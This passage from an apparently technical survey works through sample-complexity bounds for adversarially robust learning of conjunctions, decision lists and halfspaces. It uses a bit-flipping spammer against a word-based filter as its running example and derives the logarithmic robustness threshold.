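These objections apply mainly to proofs that a learner succeeds. A proof of failure under the uniform distribution is harder to dismiss, because that distribution has the smallest possible α and belongs to every log-Lipschitz family. If a class needs exponentially many examples under the uniform distribution, no learner can be guaranteed to succeed across the whole family with fewer.

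## Why does the number of examples grow exponentially with the budget?

A robust learner can need exponentially many examples even when inputs are drawn uniformly at random. Gourdeau and colleagues proved this in 2022 for monotone conjunctions, using the exact-in-the-ball definition of robustness. For any constant κ below 2, and any budget ρ large enough for that κ, a learner needs more than 2^(κρ) examples. Since κ can be arbitrarily close to 2, this lower bound nearly quadruples with each extra bit the adversary can flip.

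The factor of four arises because one more flip lets the adversary complete a conjunction that is two variables longer, and positive examples of that conjunction are four times as rare. The conjunction can grow by two variables per flip because a random input already has about half of its variables set to 1, and the adversary only has to flip the rest. Positive examples become rarer because a random input satisfies a conjunction of length k with probability 1/2^k, so each extra variable halves their number in a sample.

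### Two rules with the same labels

The proof uses two conjunctions, c₁ and c₂, each of length 2ρ, with no variable in common. They use 4ρ variables in total, so the budget ρ can be at most n/4. For the 1,000-word filter and a budget of 8, c₁ could mark a message as spam if it contains all 16 words on one list, and c₂ if it contains all 16 words on another. Under the uniform distribution, each word appears in half of all messages, independently of the others.

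A random message contains every word on a given list with probability 1/2^(2ρ), which is the same as 4^(−ρ). For ρ = 8, that is 1 in 65,536. The lists share no words, so both rules label a random message 0 with probability (1 − 4^(−ρ))². For m independent messages,

Pr[both rules label all m examples 0] = (1 − 4^(−ρ))^(2m).

This probability is at least 1/2 as long as 2m·ln(1/(1 − 4^(−ρ))) is at most ln 2. For a small number p, ln(1/(1 − p)) is very close to p, so the condition is roughly

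m ≤ (ln 2 / 2)·4^ρ ≈ 0.347·4^ρ.

For ρ = 8, the right-hand side is about 22,700. With that many training messages, there is an even chance that none is spam under either rule.

Without an adversary, such a sample would do little harm, because a filter that always answers "legitimate" disagrees with either rule on only 1 message in 65,536.

### What the adversary can reach

Suppose the spammer starts from a random message that contains at least ρ of the 2ρ words on the second list, but not every word on the first. The spammer can add the missing words from the second list with at most ρ flips. Then c₂ outputs 1, but c₁ still outputs 0 because none of the added words are on the first list.

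The number of second-list words in a random message is symmetric around ρ, so it is at least ρ with probability at least 1/2. The message lacks some word on the first list with probability 1 − 4^(−ρ). These events are independent, so the exact-in-the-ball risk of one rule against the other satisfies

R(c₁, c₂) ≥ (1 − 4^(−ρ))/2.

This is nearly one half, and it is above 5/12 for every ρ of at least 2.

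This bound is enough for Gourdeau and colleagues' argument, but the true risk is higher. The bound includes only attacks that complete the second list, and the spammer can just as easily complete the first. The spammer fails only when the message contains fewer than ρ words from each list, which happens at most a quarter of the time, so the risk is at least 75 per cent. For ρ = 8, it is about 84 per cent.

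### Why every learner fails on one of them

The last step is the random-target argument from the distribution-free case. A fair coin chooses c₁ or c₂ as the target. With probability at least 1/2, every label in the sample is 0 whichever way the coin lands, so the learner outputs the same hypothesis h in both cases. By the triangle inequality, the robust risks of h against the two rules add up to at least 5/12, so their average is at least 5/24. The learner's expected robust risk is then at least

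1/2 × 5/24 = 5/48 ≈ 0.104.

A learner that meets the standard ε = δ = 0.05 has an expected risk below 0.1, so no learner can meet that standard with 0.347·4^ρ examples or fewer.

The two figures are close, but the learner's failure is substantial. Whenever a sample's labels would all be 0 under both rules, h has a robust risk of at least 5/24 (about 21 per cent) against one of them. So for at least one of the two rules, the learner has a risk this high at least a quarter of the time.

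The proof assumes almost nothing about the learner, which may have unlimited computing power and output any function. It may even be given that the data are uniform and that the target is one of these two rules. With no spam in the sample, the elimination algorithm would still require all 1,000 words before marking a message as spam, so a spammer could get past it by completing the target's list. A filter that labels every message legitimate fails in the same way. A filter that marks a message as spam when either list is complete makes the opposite mistake, because someone can get a legitimate message blocked by adding the words on the wrong list.

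### From hundreds of examples to hundreds of billions

| Budget ρ | Length of each rule | Inputs each rule labels 1 | Examples that are not enough (0.347·4^ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 1 in 1,024 | about 355 |
| 7 | 14 | 1 in 16,384 | about 5,700 |
| 8 | 16 | 1 in 65,536 | about 22,700 |
| 10 | 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | about 363,000 |
| 20 | 40 | 1 in 1.1 trillion | about 3.8 × 10^11 |

With 1,000 words and no adversary, 13,900 examples are enough under any distribution. With an adversary, the lower bound on the number of examples needed first exceeds 13,900 at a budget of eight flips, so a budget of eight definitely raises the requirement.

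The budget probably starts to make a difference earlier, because the figure of 13,900 has to cover the worst distribution, while the table covers only the uniform one. On uniform data with no adversary, the elimination algorithm needs only about 320 examples for ε = δ = 0.05. If the target has length 5 or more, it outputs 1 on at most 1 input in 32. The algorithm errs only on inputs where the target outputs 1, so its error is at most about 3 per cent. If the target is shorter, 320 examples are enough to identify it exactly with 95 per cent probability. Compared with these 320 examples, the budget already makes a difference at five flips.

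The theorem requires κ to be below 2 because the constant 0.347 makes the proof's bound always somewhat less than 4^ρ = 2^(2ρ). For any κ below 2, the bound exceeds 2^(κρ) once ρ is large enough. Gourdeau and colleagues note that ρ = 2 is enough for κ = 1, and ρ = 6 for κ = 1.7.

The bound depends on the input length n only through the condition that ρ is at most n/4, so the table would be the same for a filter with a million words.

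### Budgets that grow with the input length

Whether the number of examples needed is polynomial in n depends on how the budget ρ grows with n. If ρ = log₂ n, then 4^ρ = n², so a robust learner needs more than about 0.35n² examples. Ordinary learning of conjunctions needs a number proportional to n. The lower bound starts to grow faster than that once ρ exceeds half of log₂ n, which is about five flips for n = 1,000. If ρ is C·log₂ n for some constant C, the bound is proportional to n^(2C), which can be very large but is still polynomial in n.

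If the budget ρ grows faster than log n, no polynomial number of examples is enough. The budget eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of log₂ n, so the bound of 0.347·4^ρ eventually exceeds n^a for every fixed a. For instance, if ρ = (log₂ n)², then 4^ρ = n^(2 log₂ n). At n = 1,024, the budget is 100 flips, about a tenth of the input, and the bound is above 10^59 examples.

Gourdeau and colleagues had already proved in 2019 that polynomially many examples are too few when the budget grows faster than log n, using the same kind of pair, two disjoint conjunctions whose length is twice the budget. The 2022 version added an explicit lower bound on the number of examples for each budget. Gourdeau's thesis restates it to cover a budget that stays constant as n grows, provided the constant is large enough for the chosen κ. Proving that polynomially many examples are enough for a budget proportional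 to log n requires an algorithm and a separate proof, because a lower bound cannot show this.

### Decision lists, formulas and linear filters

The lower bound also holds for every class that contains the monotone conjunctions, because a learner for such a class must succeed on every target in it, including the two hard conjunctions. Letting the learner choose from more hypotheses doesn't help, because the proof already allows it to output any function.

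Three well-known classes contain the conjunctions. A decision list can express "prize and claim" as "if 'prize' is absent, output 0; if 'claim' is absent, output 0; otherwise output 1". A formula in conjunctive normal form (CNF) is an "and" of clauses, each of which is an "or" of variables or their negations. A conjunction is a CNF formula with one variable in each clause. A halfspace, also called a linear classifier, adds up the weights of the bits that are 1 and outputs 1 if the total reaches a threshold. It becomes a conjunction if each required word has weight 1, every other word has weight 0, and the threshold is the number of required words. The linear spam filters that researchers attacked in 2004 were halfspaces.

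The hard rules for conjunctions label almost everything 0, so it is reasonable to object that no real training set consists entirely of legitimate mail. The larger classes, however, need many examples even when the labels are balanced. Suppose a message is spam if it contains "lottery" or if it contains all 16 words on a list. Half of all messages are then spam. Two such rules with different lists still agree on a sample of 22,700 messages at least half the time. A spammer with eight flips can make them disagree starting from at least three-quarters of the messages without "lottery", which is three-eighths of all messages. Each rule is a decision list, a CNF formula and a halfspace, so all three classes need more than 22,700 examples.

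### Concentration of measure

Diochnos and colleagues derived exponential lower bounds differently. They started from their 2018 result that, under the uniform distribution, about 1.17√n flips can raise an error of 0.01 to a robust risk of 1/2.

The underlying fact is called concentration of measure. In 1,000 fair coin flips, the number of heads is rarely far from 500. About half of all 1,000-bit strings have at most 500 ones. Adding every string that differs from one of these in at most 50 bits gives all the strings with at most 550 ones, which are 99.9 per cent of the total. Other sets that contain half the strings expand at least about as fast in this way.

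In *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) extended the argument to many other distributions. They used a concentration function, α(b), which is the largest probability that can remain outside a set with initial probability at least 1/2 after the set expands by distance b. (This α is unrelated to the constant in the log-Lipschitz condition.) They proved that if a hypothesis has ordinary error above α(b), an adversary with budget b can raise its robust risk above 1/2.

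Suppose the error region E has probability greater than α(b), but its b-expansion has probability at most 1/2. Let S be the set of inputs outside that expansion, so S has probability at least 1/2. By the definition of α(b), the b-expansion of S has probability at least 1 − α(b), so it must overlap E. Some member of S is then within distance b of E, which contradicts the definition of S. The b-expansion of E must therefore have probability greater than 1/2. Once the risk is above 1/2, a further b₂ flips raise it to at least 1 − α(b₂).

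If the bits are independent, whatever each one's probability of being 1, a 1995 inequality by Talagrand gives α(b) ≤ 2e^(−b²/n). An adversary can therefore raise an error of ε to a risk of at least 1/2 with about √(n·ln(2/ε)) flips. For n = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, that is about 73 flips, twice the 37 given by the more specialised argument for the uniform distribution, but the inequality covers words of any frequency.

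Because of the logarithm in this formula, the spammer can offset a large reduction in the learner's error with a much smaller increase in budget. If the learner reduces its error from one in a hundred to one in a million, the spammer's budget only has to rise from 73 flips to about 120.

### From magnified errors to a count of examples

*Lower Bounds for Adversarially Robust PAC Learning* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) turned this into a lower bound on the number of examples. The proof requires a class containing two functions that disagree on at most 1/(100m) of inputs, where m is the sample size. Conjunctions meet this condition under the uniform distribution, because adding one variable to a conjunction of k − 1 variables changes its output on exactly 1 input in 2^k.

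With probability at least 0.99, the sample contains no input on which the two functions disagree. The learner then cannot tell them apart, and against one of them its ordinary error is at least half of that tiny share, so it is at least proportional to 1/m. By concentration, a budget proportional to √(n·ln m) raises this error to a robust risk of 0.99. A learner can therefore withstand a budget of ρ only if √(n·ln m) is at least proportional to ρ, which means

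m ≥ 2^(Ω(ρ²/n)),

where Ω(ρ²/n) stands for at least some positive constant times ρ²/n.

When ρ is much smaller than √n, the exponent is close to 0 and the bound is trivial. For n = 1,000, ρ²/n is only 0.064 at 8 flips and reaches 1 at about 32 flips, before we multiply by the constant. The next table compares the two lower bounds for budgets that grow at different rates.

| Budget ρ | Gourdeau and colleagues, conjunctions | Diochnos and colleagues, general |
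|---|---|---|
| log₂ n | about 0.35n² | no useful bound |
| √n | about 0.35·4^(√n) | a constant |
| √n·log₂ n | about 0.35·n^(2√n) | n^(Ω(log n)) |
| n/log₂ n | about 0.35·4^(n/log₂ n) | 2^(Ω(n/(log n)²)) |

The difference comes from the shape of the error region. The concentration argument must hold for any shape, including a Hamming ball, which expands slowly. The set of inputs that contain all 16 words on a list expands much faster. It makes up only 1 input in 65,536, but the spammer can reach it from about 60 per cent of all messages with eight flips or fewer. For a Hamming ball of the same size with n = 1,000, Diochnos and colleagues' large-n formula gives about 66 flips to reach the ball from half of all inputs.

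The concentration bound applies much more widely, however. It covers halfspaces on real-valued data from a Gaussian distribution or from the surface of a sphere, and any other class with suitably close pairs on a similarly concentrated distribution. It also rules out very weak guarantees, since it holds even for ε = 0.9 and δ = 0.49. (A learner that guesses each label at random is right half the time, so for randomised hypotheses the limit is ε = 0.49.)

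For halfspaces under the Gaussian distribution, Diochnos and colleagues also show that at least half of all targets are hard, so the result doesn't depend on a few unusual targets. Similarly, for conjunctions, if we choose the two lists at random, the same proof gives an expected robust risk of at least 5/48, averaged over all targets of length 2ρ.

A stronger adversary can also delete a small fraction of the training examples before it attacks at test time. It removes every example on which the two close functions disagree, so the learner never sees one, however large the sample. A test-time budget of √n, up to logarithmic factors, then makes robust learning impossible with any amount of data. The fraction deleted can be as small as one over any chosen polynomial in n, and every remaining label is correct.

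These results all use the exact-in-the-ball definition, so they don't conflict with the constant-factor limit that *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* proves for the constant-in-the-ball definition.

Diochnos and colleagues left open the exact budget at which the number of examples needed becomes superpolynomial. Three months later, Gourdeau and colleagues showed that for conjunctions, any budget that grows faster than logarithmically is enough, even one far below √n. The question remained open for practical distributions, such as images or recorded speech, because nobody had proved that they are concentrated in the same way.

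### What the exponential bound leaves out

Gourdeau and colleagues note that their 2022 bound does not include the error allowance ε, the log-Lipschitz constant α, or the number k of bits that each rule in a k-decision list may test. They derived the bound from conjunctions under the uniform distribution, where α and k are both 1, and they ruled out only a fixed level of risk. The true requirement can be much higher than the figures in the table.

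The proof uses rules of length 2ρ so that the adversary can reach a disagreement from about half of all inputs or more. If the learner must get its robust risk down to ε = 0.05, a smaller share is enough, so the rules can be longer. For example, if the spammer has only five flips against the two 16-word lists, the attack works only from messages that contain at least 11 words from one of the lists, which is about 20 per cent of all messages. The learner's risk against one of the two rules must then be at least 10 per cent whenever the sample fails to separate them. For ε = δ = 0.05, 22,700 examples are therefore too few even at ρ = 5, where the table gives only 355.

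The distribution can matter even more. Suppose each word appears independently in one message in ten, which is allowed for α = 9, and the two lists have ten words each. Only one message in ten billion contains every word on a given list, but 65 per cent contain at least one, and a spammer with nine flips can add the others. The same calculation as before shows that about 3.5 billion examples are not enough, compared with about 91,000 for nine flips under the uniform distribution.

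The lower bound doesn't show how the number of examples depends on k, because every class of k-decision lists contains the conjunctions and so inherits the same bound. In their 2022 paper, Gourdeau and colleagues left open the problem of finding lower bounds that depend on ε, α and k, and suggested that this might need other techniques.

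## How large a budget can a polynomial number of examples withstand?

Polynomially many examples are enough to learn monotone conjunctions robustly if the budget grows no faster than log n. Gourdeau and colleagues proved this in 2019 for all log-Lipschitz distributions, under the exact-in-the-ball definition. Their proof uses the ordinary elimination algorithm, which takes no account of the adversary and never sees an altered example. Only the sample size differs from standard learning.

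The proof relies on the fact that elimination can miss spam but never labels a legitimate message as spam. The spammer can therefore cause an error only with a message that contains every word in the target rule, and so is spam, but lacks some other word the filter still requires. If the target rule is short, the learner can remove all the surplus words from the filter, and if it is long, the spammer can rarely produce a message that contains every word in it.

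Both cases use η = 1/(1 + α), where α is the log-Lipschitz constant. Each bit has probability at least η of being 0 and at least η of being 1, whatever the other bits are. η is 1/2 under the uniform distribution and 0.1 when α = 9.

### Short targets: learn the rule exactly

Let l be the length of the target, and take any word that is not in it. Elimination drops this word as soon as it sees a message that lacks the word but contains all l target words. That condition fixes l + 1 bits, so a random message meets it with probability at least η^(l+1). The chance that none of m messages meets it is at most

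(1 − η^(l+1))^m ≤ e^(−m·η^(l+1)).

If m is at least (ln n + ln(1/δ))/η^(l+1), this chance is at most δ/n. There are at most n surplus words, so the chance that any of them survives is at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the hypothesis is therefore identical to the target and has robust risk 0 for every budget.

For 1,000 words and δ = 0.05, ln n + ln(1/δ) is ln 20,000, or about 9.9. Under the uniform distribution, about 80 messages are enough to identify the rule "prize and claim" among all possible conjunctions, while a rule of length 10 needs about 20,000 messages. Each extra word in the rule doubles the number of messages, or multiplies it by 1 + α in general, so this method needs only polynomially many examples as long as l is at most a constant times log n.

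### Long targets: out of the spammer's reach

Suppose the target has 40 words and the data are uniform. A random message lacks about 20 of them, and a spammer with five flips can add only five. The attack can work only on messages that lack at most five of the words, which are fewer than one in a million.

Under other log-Lipschitz distributions, the target words can be more common and can depend on one another. The standard bounds for sums of independent coin flips then don't apply. Gourdeau and colleagues instead use a martingale argument, which allows each bit to depend on the earlier ones.

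Go through the target words one at a time, and let X_i be 1 if the i-th word is present and 0 if it is absent. Whatever the earlier words were, X_i is 1 with probability at most 1 − η. Now keep a running score, starting from Z_0 = 0:

Z_k = X_1 + … + X_k − k(1 − η).

A word that is present raises the score by η, and an absent word lowers it by 1 − η. Given everything so far, the expected change is never positive, so the sequence of scores is called a supermartingale. A gambler's total winnings behave this way if every game is fair or unfavourable, even if the stakes depend on earlier results.

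The score never changes by more than 1 in a single step, so the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality limits how far it is likely to rise:

Pr[Z_l ≥ λ] ≤ e^(−λ²/(2l)).

The spammer can complete the rule only if at least l − ρ target words are already present. In terms of the score, this means that Z_l is at least l − ρ − (1 − η)l, which equals ηl − ρ. If the budget ρ is at most ηl/2, then ηl − ρ is at least ηl/2, and setting λ = ηl/2 gives

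Pr[the spammer can complete the rule] ≤ e^(−η²l/8).

This is at most ε once l ≥ (8/η²)·ln(1/ε).

The robust risk is then at most ε even if the algorithm has learned nothing, and a filter that calls every message legitimate would do just as well. In the 100-bit experiment by Diochnos and colleagues, for example, elimination kept all 100 variables when the target had 20. With five flips, a spammer could still defeat that hypothesis on only about 2 per cent of inputs, because the rest lack more than five of the 20 target bits.

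So robust learning doesn't require the learner to find the target unless ε is small enough. Gourdeau and colleagues point out that when the robust risk is below the probability of every ball of radius ρ, the hypothesis cannot be wrong anywhere, because an error on one input makes every input within distance ρ count toward the robust risk. For 1,000 uniform bits and five flips, each ball has a probability of about 10^(−288), so an ε of 0.05 allows many mistakes.

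### Where the two cases meet

For a budget of ln n, Gourdeau and colleagues divide the two cases at the length

l₀ = max((2/η)·ln n, (8/η²)·ln(1/ε)).

The first term ensures that ρ is at most ηl/2, and the second that the martingale bound is at most ε. The learner draws enough examples to identify any target of length up to l₀:

m = (ln n + ln(1/δ))/η^(l₀+1).

The same algorithm handles both cases. If the target has length at most l₀, elimination finds it with probability at least 1 − δ. If the target is longer, the hypothesis is safe even if elimination doesn't find the target.

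Since l₀ grows only logarithmically in n and 1/ε, m is polynomial in both. Substituting l₀ into the formula gives

m = (1 + α)·max(n^a, (1/ε)^b)·ln(n/δ),

where a = 2(1 + α)·ln(1 + α) and b = 8(1 + α)²·ln(1 + α). These degrees are large even for well-behaved data:

| α | Degree in n (a) | Degree in 1/ε (b) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (uniform) | 2.8 | 22 |
| 2 | 6.6 | 79 |
| 9 | 46 | 1,842 |

For a budget of C·ln n, the first term of l₀ becomes (2C/η)·ln n, which multiplies the degree in n by C. The number of examples is still polynomial for any constant C.

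### The robustness threshold

The lower bound proved earlier shows that any budget growing faster than log n requires superpolynomially many examples, even on uniform data. Together the two results show that the robustness threshold of monotone conjunctions under log-Lipschitz distributions is log n. Gourdeau defines the robustness threshold of a class of functions under a family of distributions as a budget function ρ(n) for which some learner succeeds with polynomially many examples, while no learner does if the budget grows faster than ρ(n).

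The threshold is a rate of growth, so it doesn't set an exact limit for a filter of a given size. The budget a learner can withstand grows with the logarithm of the input length and is therefore a shrinking share of the input. If a filter can withstand 10 flips with 1,000 words, the same rate allows about 20 with a million, because the base-2 logarithm rises from about 10 to about 20. The share of bits the adversary can flip falls from 1 per cent to 0.002 per cent.

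### A 1,000-word filter and five flips

For a filter with n = 1,000, uniform data and ε = δ = 0.05, the two terms of l₀ are about 28 and 96, and the formula gives about 10^30 examples.

Most of that comes from the inequalities in the proof. For uniform data, we can keep the two cases but replace the martingale bound with the exact probability. The spammer can complete a rule of length l with five flips only if a random message lacks at most five of its words. The number of missing words follows a binomial distribution, so this probability is

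(1 + l + C(l,2) + C(l,3) + C(l,4) + C(l,5))/2^l,

where C(l,j) is the number of ways to choose j words from l. For l = 18 it is 12,616/262,144, or 4.8 per cent. For l = 17 it is 7.2 per cent. Targets of 18 words or more are therefore safe without being learned.

The learner has to identify only targets of up to 17 words. By the formula for short targets, it can do so with 2^18 × ln 20,000 examples, or about 2.6 million. Among that many random messages, about 20 contain all the words in a 17-word rule, and the learner has to use those 20 to rule out the other 983 words.

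The constants in the proof account for the rest of the 10^30. Gourdeau and colleagues split ηl in half, using one half to cover the budget and the other to cover chance. Solving their inequality for ρ = 5 without the split lowers the crossover from 96 words to 42. Each step changes the score by between −(1 − η) and η, a range of length 1, which permits a sharper form of Azuma–Hoeffding that lowers the crossover to 22, close to the exact 18.

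The sharper form also resolves a small discrepancy in the literature. In 2022, Gourdeau and colleagues restated the result on long conjunctions with the second condition as l ≥ (4/η²)·ln(1/ε), where the original has an 8 in place of the 4. The proof that Gourdeau later printed for this version still uses the 8, but the statement with the 4 is correct because the sharper inequality requires only a 2.

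### The rules that are hardest to learn

The two cases also show that rules of intermediate length cause trouble when the sample is too small. With the baseline of 13,900 examples and uniform data, elimination identifies any rule of up to nine words with 95 per cent probability. Rules of 18 words or more are safe against five flips. Rules of 10 to 17 words have neither guarantee.

A spammer can often satisfy a rule of 14 words even though the learner may have seen no spam. A random message contains all 14 words with probability 1 in 16,384, so about 43 per cent of samples of this size contain no spam. A filter trained on such a sample still requires all 1,000 words. A random message lacks at most five of the 14 words with probability 21 per cent, and the spammer can turn any such message into spam that gets through.

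More data raises the lower end of this range, and a larger budget raises the upper end. A learner needs enough data for the two ends to meet.

### How close are the upper and lower bounds?

The table below applies the same calculation to other budgets. The third column is 2^L × ln 20,000, where L is the shortest length at which a rule is safe. The fourth is the general lower bound of 0.347·4^ρ from the previous section.

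| Budget ρ | Shortest safe rule (L words) | Examples that are enough | Examples that are not enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | about 320 | – |
| 2 | 11 | about 20,000 | about 5 |
| 5 | 18 | about 2.6 million | about 355 |
| 8 | 26 | about 665 million | about 22,700 |
| 10 | 30 | about 10.6 billion | about 363,000 |
| 20 | 53 | about 8.9 × 10^16 | about 3.8 × 10^11 |

At five flips the two figures differ by a factor of about 7,300, and at 20 flips by more than 200,000. They nevertheless have the same leading exponent. A rule of length l lacks about l/2 words in a random message, give or take a multiple of √l. For a fixed ε, a rule is therefore safe once its length exceeds 2ρ by some multiple of √ρ. The number of examples that are enough is then

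4^(ρ(1 + o(1)))·ln(n/δ),

where o(1) stands for a quantity that shrinks to 0 as ρ grows. The convergence is slow. Between five and ten flips, the upper bound grows by a factor of about 5.3 per flip, and between ten and 20 by about 4.9. The lower bound grows by exactly 4.

The published crossover has a larger exponent. Under the uniform distribution its first term is 4ρ, which leads to 16^ρ examples rather than 4^ρ. For a budget of log₂ n, the 16^ρ bound grows like n⁴, while the degree of the 4^ρ bound approaches 2, which is the degree of the lower bound.

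Much of the remaining gap exists because the lower bound is too low for ε = δ = 0.05, as the two 16-word lists showed. Two separate 17-word lists raise it further. With five flips, a spammer can complete at least one list in 13.8 per cent of all messages, so a learner that cannot tell the two rules apart has a robust risk of at least 6.9 per cent against one of them. The chance that 150,000 examples are all labelled 0 under both rules is just over 10 per cent. The learner therefore fails more than 5 per cent of the time on one of the rules, so 150,000 examples are not enough.

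The number of examples required for five flips is therefore between 150,000 and 2.6 million, bounds that differ by a factor of about 17. Lists one word shorter than the shortest safe rule give the same factor for every other positive budget in the table. Most of the 7,300-fold gap therefore arose because the lower figure was too low.

The number of words, n, matters much less than the budget because it enters the upper bound only through ln(n/δ). For five flips, a filter with a million words needs about 4.4 million examples, compared with 2.6 million for a thousand words. A sixth flip raises the requirement to about 21 million.

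### Accuracy and uneven word frequencies

The published bound is especially loose in its dependence on ε. Under the uniform distribution, tightening ε from 0.05 to 0.01 multiplies its degree-22 term by about 3 × 10^15. In the exact calculation for five flips, the same change lengthens the shortest safe rule from 18 words to 22 and raises the number of examples from 2.6 million to about 42 million, a factor of 16. For a fixed budget, the exact requirement grows like 1/ε times a power of log(1/ε), so its degree in 1/ε is barely above 1.

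For less even distributions, the published formula can be useless at realistic sizes. With α = 9 and ε = 0.05, l₀ is about 2,400, which is more than the number of words in the filter, so every possible target counts as short. The learner would need about 10^1,002 examples to guarantee that it identifies the longest target, but there are only about 10^301 different messages.

Part of the difficulty is that the proof combines two opposite worst cases. For short targets, it assumes that each target word may be as rare as one message in ten, which makes spam hard to find. For long targets, it assumes that each may be as common as nine messages in ten, which makes the rule easy to complete. No word is both. If words are independent and equally common, we can again replace the inequalities with exact probabilities, for n = 1,000, five flips and ε = δ = 0.05:

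| Share of messages containing each word | Shortest safe rule | Examples that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 8 words | about 110 million |
| 1 in 2 | 18 words | about 2.6 million |
| 9 in 10 | 103 words | about 4.6 million |

Common words make long rules reachable, but they also make spam frequent enough to learn from. Rare words require more examples, because a spammer can add a missing word with one flip however rare it is, while the learner has to wait for it to appear. These figures apply only to independent words. When words depend on one another, a polynomial number of examples is still enough by the general formula, but with the degrees given above.

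## Does the logarithmic limit hold for richer classes of rules?

For any fixed k, polynomially many examples are enough to learn k-decision lists robustly against log n flips. Gourdeau and colleagues proved this in 2022 for all log-Lipschitz distributions, which extends the result for monotone conjunctions to a much richer class. They asked whether the same holds under the uniform distribution for every class that has an ordinary learner with polynomial sample complexity. Error-correcting codes give a counterexample class with only two functions, and related constructions show that the result also fails for two standard classes, DNF formulas and halfspaces.

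### Where two decision lists disagree

A k-decision list is an ordered list of if-then rules, each testing at most k bits. The first rule that applies gives the label, and the last rule always applies.

The proof for conjunctions used the fact that elimination errs in only one direction. Two decision lists can disagree in both directions and in many places, so Gourdeau and colleagues sort the disagreements by the pair of rules that causes them. When rule i of the target and rule j of the hypothesis apply to the same message and give different labels, every earlier test in both lists has failed. Each test is an "and" of at most k conditions, so it fails when at least one of them is false, which is an "or" of at most k conditions. The messages that belong to this pair of rules are therefore exactly those that satisfy a k-CNF formula, a CNF formula with at most k variables per clause.

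For example, suppose the target marks a message as spam if it contains "prize" and "claim", while the hypothesis looks for "prize" and "urgent". The hypothesis misses spam exactly when

prize ∧ claim ∧ (¬prize ∨ ¬urgent),

where ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or". This is a 2-CNF formula, and so is the one for legitimate messages that the hypothesis blocks.

The whole error region is a union of polynomially many such formulas in n, so the robust risk is at most the sum of the probabilities of their ρ-expansions. To bound it, we need only show that if random inputs rarely satisfy a k-CNF formula, an adversary with log n flips can rarely make them satisfy it.

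Ordinary learning theory avoids this work by introducing a new bit for every possible test of k bits, which turns a k-decision list into a 1-decision list over about n^k bits. But Gourdeau and colleagues noted in 2021 that log n flips in the original input can change a number of new bits proportional to n. An adversary with a logarithmic budget over the original bits would therefore have a far larger budget over the new bits.

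### The induction on k

The central theorem says that for each k and α there are constants C₁ to C₄ with the following property. If a random input satisfies a k-CNF formula with probability less than

C₁·ε^C₂·min(ε^C₃, n^(−C₄)),

then the log n-expansion of the formula's satisfying inputs has probability at most ε.

For k = 1, the formula is a conjunction of bits and negated bits. If random inputs rarely satisfy it, it must be long, and by the martingale argument for long conjunctions, flipping log n bits can rarely make a random input satisfy it. For larger k, the proof has two cases.

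In the first case, the formula has many clauses with no variable in common. Each of them fails with probability at least η = 1/(1 + α)^k, whatever happens in the others. One flip changes one variable, so it can repair at most one of these clauses. They therefore behave like the separate words of a long conjunction, and the same argument applies once their number reaches

M = max((4/η²)·log(1/ε), 2ρ/η).

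Under the uniform distribution, an exact calculation for five flips and ε = 0.05 shows that 40 disjoint two-word clauses are enough, compared with 18 single words. A two-word clause fails only a quarter of the time, so it takes more of them to exhaust the adversary's budget.

In the second case, the formula has fewer than M disjoint clauses. We choose a set of disjoint clauses to which no other clause can be added, so every remaining clause shares a variable with the set. Fixing the values of all the set's variables settles or shortens each remaining clause, which leaves a (k−1)-CNF formula.

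In the 2-CNF formula (x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (x₂ ∨ x₃) ∧ (x₁ ∨ x₄), the first clause alone is such a set, because the other two each share a variable with it. Setting x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 leaves only the condition x₃ = 1, while x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 leaves only x₄ = 1. The formula is true if both x₁ and x₂ are 1 and false if both are 0.

The original formula is the union of these smaller formulas, one for each way of setting the fixed variables. None is more likely to be satisfied than the original. Since M is logarithmic in n and 1/ε, there are polynomially many smaller formulas, say A. The theorem for k − 1 limits the expansion of each one to ε/A, so their expansions sum to at most ε.

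Both the 2022 paper and Gourdeau's thesis give the number of settings as at most 2^k·2^M. This appears to be a slip, because M clauses of k variables contain kM variables, which have 2^(kM) settings. For k = 2 and M = 40, the correct count is 2^80 rather than the published 2^42. The theorem still holds because 2^(kM) is polynomial when M is logarithmic. The published degrees also remain correct, since the paper's final formulas round up by more than the correction adds.

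### Running an ordinary learner at higher accuracy

The theorem turns any learner that outputs k-decision lists into a robust one. Gourdeau and colleagues use an algorithm that Rivest published in 1987. It repeatedly finds a test for which all the remaining examples that pass have the same label, adds a rule with that test and label to the list, and removes those examples. Like elimination, the algorithm ignores the adversary, but its ordinary error must be small enough that every formula in the error region meets the theorem's condition.

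That error is polynomial in ε and 1/n, so the number of examples is polynomial in 1/ε and n. The published degree is O(8^k(1 + α)^(2k²)) in 1/ε, and k times that in n. For k = 2 and uniform data, the expressions inside the O are about 16,000 for 1/ε and 33,000 for n.

These figures are loose partly because the final formulas use the largest value of k at every step of the induction. Using each step's own value of k, with the corrected count, gives a degree of 2,064 in 1/ε and 12,384 in n. These degrees are still too high to be useful for a real filter, because n^12,384 exceeds 2^n, the number of possible messages, until n reaches about 220,000.

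The bounds are much better for the simpler 1-decision lists, where each disagreement is a conjunction, so the proof needs no induction. If two lists disagree on a message that exits both within the first d rules, they disagree with probability at least 1/(1 + α)^(2d). A small enough ordinary error therefore rules out early disagreements, and the adversary can seldom push a message past the first d rules.

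For 2-decision lists and monotone k-decision lists, whose tests never require a bit to be 0, Gourdeau and colleagues use a rule of logic called resolution, which derives (a ∨ b) from the clauses (a ∨ c) and (b ∨ ¬c). They add every clause they can derive this way, then look for a cover, a set of literals (variables or negated variables) that includes at least one from every clause. After resolution, the literals of a smallest cover never contradict one another, so setting them all to true satisfies the formula. A formula with a cover of s literals is therefore true with probability at least 1/(1 + α)^s. If the probability is lower, the formula has no cover of s or fewer literals, and a standard theorem about hypergraphs then guarantees many disjoint clauses.

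This argument fails for general lists because resolution can lengthen clauses. For instance, resolving (x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₃) with (¬x₁ ∨ x₄ ∨ x₅) gives a clause of four variables. Repeated resolution can produce clauses whose length grows with n, and that length would appear in the degree of the polynomial.

The next table gives the degrees for uniform data and a budget of log₂ n, leaving out the ordinary learner's own dependence on n.

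| Class and method | Degree in 1/ε | Degree in n |
|---|---|---|
| 1-decision lists | 32 | 8 |
| 2-decision lists, by resolution | 384 | 2,304 |
| 2-decision lists, by induction | 2,064 | 12,384 |
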